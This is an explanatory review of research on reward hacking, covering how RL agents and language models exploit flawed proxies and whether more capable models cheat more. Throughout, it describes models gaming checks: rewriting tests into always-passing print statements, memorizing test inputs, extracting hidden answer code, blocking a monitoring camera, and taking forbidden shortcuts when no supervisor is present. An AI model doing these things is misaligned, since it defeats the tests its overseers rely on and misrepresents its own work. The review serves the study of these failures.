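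The traffic agents also found the same trick as before, blocking the on-ramp so that highway traffic could move freely. The pandemic agents seem to have behaved less sensibly than the large ones in the original experiment. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses the same set-up as *Correlated Proxies*, the proxy leads to a policy that keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected. That is easier to call a failure than early action is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the pandemic simulation's true reward as a balance of infections, political disruption and smooth policy changes, so an agent can lose reward for abrupt changes as well as for unpopular ones.

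The later experiments in the glucose simulation swap the two rewards, making cost the proxy and the patient's health the true objective. Training on cost severely harms health, and Pan and colleagues had earlier found that training on health raises cost. Neither quantity is a safe substitute for the other, and what counts as damage depends on which one the researcher treats as the true objective.

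None of these later runs varies network size, so they don't repeat the test of capability. *Correlated Proxies* does test optimization pressure, by varying how strongly the agent has to stay close to the base policy. In traffic, where the proxy is average speed, the best setting gave a true reward of −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy's. With no such restriction, the same proxy gave the −57,380 in the table, far worse than the base policy's.

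### Proxies drawn at random

Karwowski and colleagues generated proxy rewards at random, which avoids the suspicion that they picked ones that fail. They used worlds small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and randomly generated worlds of up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make proxies that ranged from nearly perfect to largely unrelated. For each proxy, they computed the best policy at increasing levels of optimization pressure and recorded its true reward.

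Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In many of the others it kept rising. The 19.3% figure depends on how many mild and severe proxies the blending produced, so, like the figure of five out of nine, it is not a general rate. It does show that declines are fairly common even when researchers aren't looking for them, but far from inevitable.

The computer could always find the best policy, so these experiments concern pressure on an agent that is already as capable as its environment allows. Karwowski and colleagues also varied how much weight the agent gave to later rewards. The decline was less severe for *myopic* agents, which give little weight to rewards beyond the next few steps.

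### Searching harder and planning further

Pan and colleagues did not test one kind of capability, the ability to search through possible plans. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) study robots that choose their actions by searching. The planner starts with a policy copied from demonstrations, simulates many random variations on its next few moves, and shifts towards those that score best. The scores come from a reward model trained on people's preferences between pairs of behaviours.

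Harder search cut true performance by up to 76%. The tasks included making two simulated robots walk and opening a drawer with a robot arm. When the reward model was trained on preferences from real people, the planner failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, although the copied policy it started from had succeeded in 10 out of 10. Throughout, the reward model correctly predicted between 75% and 97% of the preferences it had not been trained on.

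Searching over more plans adds optimization pressure in the same sense as best-of-n, since the reward model and the robot stay the same. But a planner's capability is also mostly its ability to search well. The result suggests that giving a robot a faster computer may change its behavior for the worse instead of simply improving it.

*MONA* (2025) varies how far ahead an agent optimizes. In one of its grid worlds, a robot earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. The robot can get more reward by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view.

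An agent that optimizes only a short way ahead does not learn to block the camera, because the payoff comes too many moves later. A longer horizon lets it learn the trick, but also tends to help with the intended task. When the researchers required two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, agents could optimize further ahead before they started to exploit the reward. Making the whole grid larger did not have this benefit, because both the intended task and the trick then took more moves.

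Whether an agent in this grid world can be useful without cheating therefore depends on how much more planning the trick needs than the intended task. If the trick needs much more, there is a range of horizons at which the agent can do the task but can't cheat. If it needs about the same, any agent that can do the task can also cheat. A designer who hasn't discovered the trick doesn't know how wide that range is, so *MONA* recommends a cautious guess.

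### Does cheating emerge suddenly during training?

These experiments mostly compare finished policies. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) looked at when reward hacking appears during training, in 15 environments that included Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. They report that it emerged gradually (over 200 or more episodes) in 67% of cases, suddenly (within 10 to 20 episodes) in 24%, and on and off in the remaining 9%.

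These figures suggest that sudden onset is a minority pattern, but there are good reasons to doubt them. Experts labelled only 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes, and the paper's own detectors labelled the rest, which the researchers admit is circular. The number of episodes is also hard to reconcile with the reported onsets. Fifteen environments, five training methods and ten seeds make 750 runs, or about 20 episodes per run, yet the paper places the onset of hacking between episodes 200 and 800. The researchers may have kept only a sample of the episodes, but then it is hard to see how they could tell an onset within 10 episodes from a slower one.

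## Why can a small gain in capability cause a sudden loss?

Suppose an agent can choose between two policies. The honest policy earns a proxy score of 10 and is worth 10 to people. The exploit earns a proxy score of 12 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, and is worth nothing to people either way. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ expects a proxy score of $12p$ from the exploit, so it switches once $12p$ exceeds 10, at about $p = 0.83$.

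| Chance that the exploit succeeds | Expected proxy score of the exploit | Best available proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.83 | 9.96 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.84 | 10.08 | 10.08 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 12.0 | 12 | 0 |

As capability rises from 0.83 to 0.84, the best available proxy score rises by less than 1% while true value falls from 10 to 0. A designer who watches only the proxy sees a flat score until the agent starts using the exploit, then a slow rise that looks like progress.

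When the proxy scores of several policies change continuously, the highest score also changes continuously, but the policy that has it can change suddenly. At the switch, the old and new policies have equal proxy scores, but their true values may be far apart.

A very small gain in skill can trigger the switch if the exploit takes many steps. Suppose it needs ten steps in a row, each succeeding with probability $q$, so the whole exploit succeeds with probability $p = q^{10}$. Raising $q$ from 0.98 to 0.985 raises $p$ from 82% to 86%, which is enough to make the agent switch from honest behavior to the exploit.

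A more capable agent may also do the honest work better, so greater capability doesn't always favour the exploit. If the honest policy earns a proxy score of $h$, and the exploit earns 12 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the agent switches to the exploit when $12p > h$. An upgrade that raises $p$ to 0.9 and $h$ to 11 leaves the agent honest, because the exploit earns only 10.8 on average. If the honest task is so difficult that $h$ is 3, the agent switches once the exploit works more than a quarter of the time.

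### A climb that changes direction

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why true reward can start to fall as optimization pressure rises. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Both the expected proxy reward and the expected true reward are weighted sums of these frequencies. The possible sets of frequencies form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, whose corners are policies that never act at random. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programme, and at least one corner is always optimal.

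Suppose training moves the policy in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. The policy moves in a straight line until it hits a side of the polytope, then continues along that side. For example, a recommender might be able to adjust the relevance $x$ and the alarm $y$ of its videos, where $x$ cannot exceed 1 and $y$ cannot exceed 3. The proxy is watch-time, $x + y$, but the true value to viewers is $2x - y$.

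| Point on the path | Relevance | Alarm | Watch-time | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Partway up the side | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Alarm reaches its limit | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

At first, the recommender raises relevance and alarm equally, and viewers like the result on balance. Once relevance reaches its limit, the recommender can raise only alarm, so every further step lowers the true value.

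If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than a right angle apart, and training starts inside the polytope, the first stretch always raises true reward. The path turns each time it meets a new side, and true reward may start to fall after any turn. The proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks along the way, from about 1.41 on the first stretch to 1 on the second in the example. Later stretches therefore point further away from the proxy's direction, which makes a decline more likely as pressure increases. Karwowski and colleagues base their rule for stopping training early on this shrinking gain. They expect ordinary training methods to follow roughly this kind of path, but they don't prove it.

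True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the random experiments. That figure counts any fall from the peak, however small or slow, so it doesn't measure how often sudden losses occur. On a path like the recommender's, true reward switches abruptly from rising to falling when the path reaches a side, but its value doesn't jump.

A jump occurs when the endpoint moves from one corner to another. Karwowski and colleagues show this in a world with two states and two actions. As they make the proxy less like the true reward, the best policy for the proxy stays at one corner until the angle between the two rewards passes a critical value, then jumps to another. The switching example has the same structure, except that a gain in skill, rather than a worse proxy, makes the second policy score higher.

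### Ties between policies

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more general results about how far the best policy can move when the reward changes slightly. The proofs assume that the reward is continuous, that the sets of states and actions are compact, and that a small change in the state or action changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. They also assume that future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 at each step. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length meets the continuity and compactness conditions automatically.

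If the reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, the value of taking any given action and acting optimally afterwards changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is $10\varepsilon$. Values therefore never jump, but policies can. Xu distinguishes two cases:

- If every state has a single best action, and this remains true for all nearby rewards, the best policy changes continuously. For a language model, which picks from a finite list of words and word-pieces, a small enough change in reward then leaves the best policy exactly as it was.
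- If two or more actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make any one of them the only best action.

Choosing evenly among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. With $m$ tied actions, a tiny change in reward can shift $(m-1)/m$ of the probability, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

To prove that the jump occurs, Xu adds $\varepsilon$ to the value of one tied action and works backwards to a reward function that produces the new values. This function differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, so an arbitrarily small change in the reward function can change which action is best.

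Xu varies the reward, not the agent's capability. In the switching example, the two changes have the same effect, because a higher $p$ raises the exploit's expected reward, $12p$. If the exploit's expected score rises continuously from below the honest score to above it, the two scores must be equal at some point, even though exact ties are rare in a problem picked at random.

True value also doesn't appear in the theorems. A jump between two policies is harmless if people like both equally, and it may even be welcome. Xu points out that designers can use a small bonus, such as one for correct formatting, to break a tie in favour of the behaviour they want.

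One of Xu's remedies, *entropy regularization*, adds a reward for acting randomly and makes the best policy change smoothly. If this bonus has weight $\tau$ in the switching example, the agent uses the exploit with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(12p - 10)/\tau}}.$$

| Chance that the exploit succeeds | True value, no bonus | True value, $\tau = 0.1$ | True value, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
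| 0.80 | 10 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

True value still collapses over a narrow range with the small bonus, but with the large one it declines slowly enough for somebody to notice. However, the large bonus also leads the agent to use the exploit when doing so isn't worthwhile, which already reduces true value by 1.7 at $p = 0.7$. Xu likewise finds that gaining stability means accepting more random behaviour.

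### When honest reward is scarce

An agent in training has no advance information about how much reward each policy would receive, so it has to try an exploit and succeed before training can reinforce it.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed this process in two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models learned to solve medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed every test earned another 3. Wu and Tang also gave the models permission to rewrite the function that ran the tests, but never prompted them to do so.

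In all five repetitions with each model, training went through three phases. In about the first ten steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but most of these failed because the new tests still contained real checks that the model's code couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that always passed.

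By the end of training, the Phi model hacked in 99.9% of its attempts at test problems and the Llama model in 78.9%. When Wu and Tang took away access to the tests, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for versions that never had access during training.

The switching rule explains why models that were such weak programmers readily rewrote the tests. If the code compiles either way, the expected reward is 0.5 plus 3 times the chance of passing. Rewriting the tests therefore yields a higher expected reward as soon as it works more often than honest programming, which rarely worked for these models.

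Wu and Tang tested whether scarce honest reward caused the return to hacking. They first gave the models easier problems. The Phi model kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, but the Llama model, which solved fewer, did. They then limited how many correct solutions, out of 256 attempts, could influence each training update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the honest phase became shorter and hacking took over earlier in both models. The second test is the stronger evidence because it changes the supply of honest reward without changing the problems.

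The result also means that extra capability can prevent the switch, if it lets a model get enough reward from honest work. The two hacking phases differed in the models' skill at the exploit. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what passing code looks like from their honest attempts, though a model could also have found the print statements by chance.

Scarcity doesn't explain every case. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Some models turned to hacking after their true reward had stopped improving, as the scarcity account predicts, but others switched from correct solutions to hacking.

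### Finding an exploit and using it

The time a model takes to discover an exploit and the speed at which the exploit then spreads are separate quantities. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both by planting known flaws in a reward. One language model judged another's answers, and an answer earned a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They tested four features on each of two sets of tasks.

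Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, beginning anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began later when the feature was rare in good answers early in training, before hacking started. In the two runs where hacking began last, the odds that an answer contained the feature were about half as high for good answers as for bad ones. In the two settings where hacking never appeared, the model may have needed longer to find the feature.

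Once hacking had begun, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps in every run except one. The exception was the fixed format, which the model produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The model's difficulty producing this format seems to have held the exploit back.

Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the emergence of hacking as gradual. In one run, it could have begun anywhere between steps 301 and 443, depending on the threshold for calling it hacking. Someone who checks every step would see a 100-step change as slow, but someone who tests the model only every 200 steps could miss it entirely.

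Performance can also improve in jumps during training when nothing is wrong with the reward. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was often in the top-left corner of a grid. The mouse first moved up or left at random, later headed reliably for the corner area, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Its performance stayed level for long periods and improved quickly between them.

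Their theory describes an idealized learner that prefers simple policies until it has enough data to justify a more complex one. If the complex policy's average reward is higher by $\Delta G$ and its complexity is higher by $\Delta\lambda$, the learner switches at a number of trials $n$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G}.$$

With invented values of $\Delta\lambda = 10$ and $\Delta G = 0.01$, the switch happens after about 9,100 trials. If the complex policy's advantage $\Delta G$ is 0.02 instead, the switch happens after about 4,200.

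If the complex policy were an exploit, true reward could fall as quickly as the proxy rose. Unlike in the switching example, the designer would see the proxy score rise sharply, but might mistake this for a breakthrough. Elliott and colleagues did not study faulty rewards, and they say the exact relationship between their idealized learner and ordinary training is still unknown.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

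Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) find in *SimHack* that counting how often a model hacks before training starts is not enough to judge the danger. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs the model could cheat by supplying its own tests, and in the rest by writing code that worked only for the examples in the question. They defined the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

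Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach onset, and some that hardly hacked reached it quickly. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each problem.

More attempts per problem can make hacking start earlier in training, because a rare hack is more likely to turn up. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is a successful hack. A training step with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems has a 23% chance of including at least one. With 64 attempts at each problem, the chance is 64%.

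Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the difficult problems for later, when there are few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. Wu and Tang created the same scarcity by limiting correct solutions.

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator to predict onset without running the training. For each problem it keeps the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws a batch of attempts $B_t$ from these probabilities $S_t$ and updates them, in simplified form, by

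$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\,S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, so a hack that succeeds on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers fitted both to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted onset for the larger model under eight training set-ups. For comparison, they also made predictions from five real runs of each set-up:

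| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation with the true order of the set-ups | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting early onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |

One set-up, with a lower learning rate, has an error of zero under both methods, presumably because its runs never reached onset. When that happens, the researchers record the last training step instead. Excluding this set-up, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

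Even a prediction based on five real training runs will misjudge the typical onset of the next five runs under the same set-up by about a quarter, so luck has a large effect on the timing. The simulator's advantage nearly disappears for the early onsets that a cautious developer would worry about most.

The simulator's rankings were still useful in practice. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. However, the simulator learns from runs in which a detector has already labelled the hacks, so it cannot predict the onset of an exploit that nobody has recognized.

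### Could the jumps come from the measurements?

Researchers have argued for years about whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if ten words in a row are right. As accuracy on each word rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also contrasts exact-match scores, which jump, with word-level probabilities, which improve smoothly.

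Smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two exam-style benchmarks by the probability the model gave the right answer and by the squared error of its predictions. Both measures still improved only after the model's general prediction error fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into web text. The sharp transitions with model size remained under a continuous measure of error. The survey also reports Krakauer and colleagues' view that no performance curve can settle the matter, because that requires identifying what changed inside the model.

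Coarse scoring can make a gradual change look sudden, but this objection applies to some reward hacking results more than others. *SimHack* defines onset as the point where a rate crosses a threshold. That rate can rise slowly, so onset shows when hacking took over but not whether the change was sudden. Three of the four transitions that Pan and colleagues report come from traffic simulations, which measure commute time and acceleration. Both measures are continuous, so coarse scoring is a less likely explanation for these three transitions. The small number of network sizes tested is a more serious problem.

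All-or-nothing scoring can also cause a real jump when it is part of the reward. Wu and Tang's models received an extra reward of 3 only if their code passed every test, so small improvements in honest programming often went unrewarded, while a working hack earned the full amount. An exploit that needs ten successful steps likewise earns reward only if all ten work. Measuring the agent's skill at each step would produce a smooth curve, but the agent would still switch to the exploit just as suddenly.

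Averages can hide sudden changes as well. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of task, and its switching points are spread evenly between $p = 0.70$ and $p = 0.95$. Average true value then declines steadily from 10 to 0 across that range, even though the agent stops doing each kind of task honestly all at once. Repeated training runs at one network size could help distinguish a gradual decline from a switch. Near a real switch, the runs should fall into two groups, one honest and one not, with few in between. The survey describes work by Zhao and colleagues on language-model abilities in which repeated runs split in this way, and the split remained under smoother scoring.

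## Do more capable language models exploit faulty objectives more?

The experiments on when reward hacking begins used small models and flaws that researchers had planted. The language models people use every day are much larger, and their developers have trained them to behave well. Since 2025, several teams have measured how often these models cheat. Some found more cheating in stronger models and others found less, partly because they measured different things.

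Three quantities can change as language models improve: how often a model exploits a flaw when it can, how difficult a flaw it can exploit, and how much harm each exploit does. Suppose an older model cheats on 20% of programming jobs with faulty tests, and each cheat takes an hour to fix. A newer model cheats on only 2% of these jobs, but its cheats are so well hidden that each takes 50 hours to find and fix. The rate of cheating has fallen by 90%, but the average time lost per job has risen from 12 minutes to an hour.

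### How often do models cheat when they can?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. They changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 4, a test might require 5. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model that passed had cheated.

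ImpossibleBench tested eight models and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more on software projects. GPT-5, the strongest, cheated on 76% of the projects when the researchers had changed one expected answer, and on 54% when they had added a test that contradicted another. It cheated on only 2.9% of the self-contained problems with one changed answer. Among Anthropic's Claude models, however, the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

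The differences between the leading models were also small. On the projects with contradictory tests, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and GPT-5 54%. With 349 tasks, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

Changes to the set-up mattered far more. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on the self-contained problems with contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. Letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the software projects from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Opus 4.1's much less. As a result, GPT-5 went from cheating slightly more than Opus 4.1 to cheating less.

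*ImpossibleBench* also counts a cheat only if it works. If two models each try to cheat on half of the tasks, and one succeeds in 40% of its attempts while the other succeeds in 80%, their scores are 20% and 40%. The stronger model would look twice as inclined to cheat, even though both tried equally often. Some of the reported trend may therefore reflect stronger models' ability to exploit harder flaws rather than a greater inclination to cheat.

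### The same model before and after training

Comparing models from different companies mixes the effect of capability with the effects of everything else the companies do differently. A blog post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, suggested comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) did this with four pairs of models. The reasoning model in each pair had been through reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers, that improved its reasoning.

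They used eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a customer-service agent has to send customers a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured how much more often it withheld the link from angry customers than from friendly ones. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The researchers chose exploits that take little skill so that weak models could carry them out too. Their results therefore mainly show how often models exploit a flaw, rather than how difficult a flaw they can exploit.

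In all four pairs, the model with more reasoning training exploited the flaws more often. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170% across the pairs, and averaged 43% in non-programming settings and 301% in programming settings. The smallest increase came from a pair in which the model with less reasoning training had already learned to imitate other models' reasoning.

This is the best evidence that a change which makes a model more capable can also make it cheat more. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including any exploits that work during training. The models may have learned to cheat because training accidentally rewarded it, not because they became better at reasoning. Cheating rose much more in programming, which fits this explanation because programming made up a good part of their training. Some of the earlier models also never got far enough in the more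 complicated settings to cheat.

Giving a finished model more time to think changes its effective capability without further training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six cheated more overall at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced cheating. Two Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, when they did no reasoning. More thinking may help a model discover an exploit or lead it to reconsider using one.

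Differences between developers remain large. Grok 4 had the highest average rate across the eight settings, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

Cheating can distort the capability measurements needed to test whether more capable models cheat more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

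METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the resulting estimate of 71 hours has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It believes Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark results and the general trend.

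Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest estimate of Sol's capability puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both. Whether Sol, the model with the highest detected rate of cheating, also looks like the most capable therefore depends on how cheats are scored. Counting them as failures makes frequent cheaters look weak, which could hide a link between capability and cheating, while counting them as successes makes those models look strong and could create such a link where none exists.

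METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Stronger coding agents and smaller gaps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result in the other direction. The researchers had coding agents build 30 pieces of software from scratch, from a small program that reads data files (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that used the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check that it can join two tables, while a hidden test might join two tables, group the result and filter it.

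Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking as the gap between the share of visible tests an agent passes, which is the proxy score, and the share of hidden tests it passes, which stands in for the true score. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones passed many more hidden tests and so had smaller gaps. Even the strongest models had some gap.

Zhao and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. They call it a coarse proxy, and a model's score is weak evidence of how well it can build an operating system.

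A more basic difficulty is that both cheating and incompetence can produce the gap. One agent in the study wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs, which is clearly an exploit. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database, and gets each feature working separately but not together, can have just as large a gap. Since nearly every agent passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100% minus the score on the hidden tests, so it has to shrink as agents become better programmers, whether or not they become more honest.

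The result still bears on the claim that true value eventually falls, because the true score rose across these models while the proxy score stayed about the same. People who switched to a stronger agent therefore got better software. If stronger agents were also more inclined to exploit the tests, their greater skill more than made up for it.

Longer tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks had larger gaps than some long ones.

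This makes it hard to predict what happens as models improve, because people tend to give stronger models longer tasks. If an upgrade reduced the gap by 10 points on any given task, but users then assigned programs ten times as long, the worst gaps would probably grow. They would grow because the tasks were longer, not because the model had become more likely to cheat on the same task.

Increasing the optimization pressure by giving the agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably help either. The typical gap never closed, and the worst gaps often grew.

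### Larger models in small worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in simple grid worlds. The models saw the grid as text and had a list of possible moves, but no description of the goal. The researchers trained them on the observed reward and recorded a hidden reward that reflected what the designers wanted.

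In a world called Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The hidden reward always penalizes taking the shortcut, but the observed reward does so only when a supervisor is present. The table gives approximate results for the two larger models after training and for three other models that were not trained on the task.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Gap |
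|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, untrained on the task | 14.8 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained on the task | 28.1 | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained on the task | 25.8 | 12.3 | 13.5 |

Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap narrows at 14 billion parameters, but their rounded figures give a gap of 15 at both sizes. The hidden reward rose from 10 to 25, so greater capability improved the outcome without reducing the damage from the flaw. The larger model probably reaches the goal more reliably but takes the shortcut just as often when nobody is watching.

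The result was less favourable in Boat Race, where the designers want the boat to complete laps but reward the agent for crossing arrow squares in the right direction. Both the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over one arrow. They ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, whereas completing laps would have given a hidden reward of about 50.

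In the same world, a capable model avoided the exploit. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any training on the task and earned a hidden reward of 48.4. Its observed reward was 24.1, slightly more than the smaller, trained models got from going back and forth. Those models settled on the exploit because they found it early and never tried a full lap, so an agent that explored better could have improved both rewards.

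The study's main weakness is that an agent which hasn't been told the goal may fail simply because it doesn't know it. When the researchers told another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Agents can also behave well by accident. In a test of whether agents accept being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well partly because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect. The 14-billion-parameter runs in Absent Supervisor and Boat Race also stopped before fully converging, for lack of money.

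### Exploits that weaker models cannot manage

Some flaws are too difficult for a weak model to exploit. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated*, many of the exploits people have found in recent models would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024. The rate of a difficult exploit should therefore jump once models become capable of it, but the post leaves open how further gains in capability would affect that rate.

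Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a jump of this kind. They trained models on competitive programming problems using an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A complete set of tests, not used in the training reward, served as the true objective. An answer counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the faulty tests but less than 10% of the complete set.

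They also showed each model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether the program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. The last column gives the share of hacks for which the model answered all three questions well:

| Parameters | Answers that were hacks | Hacks the model could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
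| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

Larger models understood the hacks better and used them more. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of complete tests passed, which measures true performance, peaked at 49% around step 100 of training and then fell to 12%, while the share of faulty tests passed reached 86%. The smallest model largely avoided the hacking that caused this drop.

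Beigi and colleagues call the pattern threshold-like, but three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold or distinguish one from a steep, smooth rise. The step from 7 to 14 billion parameters is also uncertain. The 62% for the 7-billion-parameter model matches the researchers' figure for a version without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned version scored 74%. If the 14-billion-parameter model was tuned, as the researchers' description of the experiment suggests, some of its lead comes from tuning rather than size.

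Models don't always use the exploits they understand. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters could explain 82% of the hacks, more than the much larger Qwen model, but only 48% of its answers were hacks. In another test, Beigi and colleagues switched the 14-billion-parameter model's reward to the complete tests partway through training, when 40% of its answers were hacks. The share of hacks fell to 3%, but the model could still explain about 73% of them. When they brought back the faulty reward, the share returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

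A low rate of cheating is therefore poor evidence that a model can't cheat, since recent training may have created no incentive to do so.

### Does a better understanding of people's wishes help?

Unlike the agents in the traffic and pandemic simulations, language models contain a lot of information about what people want, which might keep them from exploiting a flawed objective.

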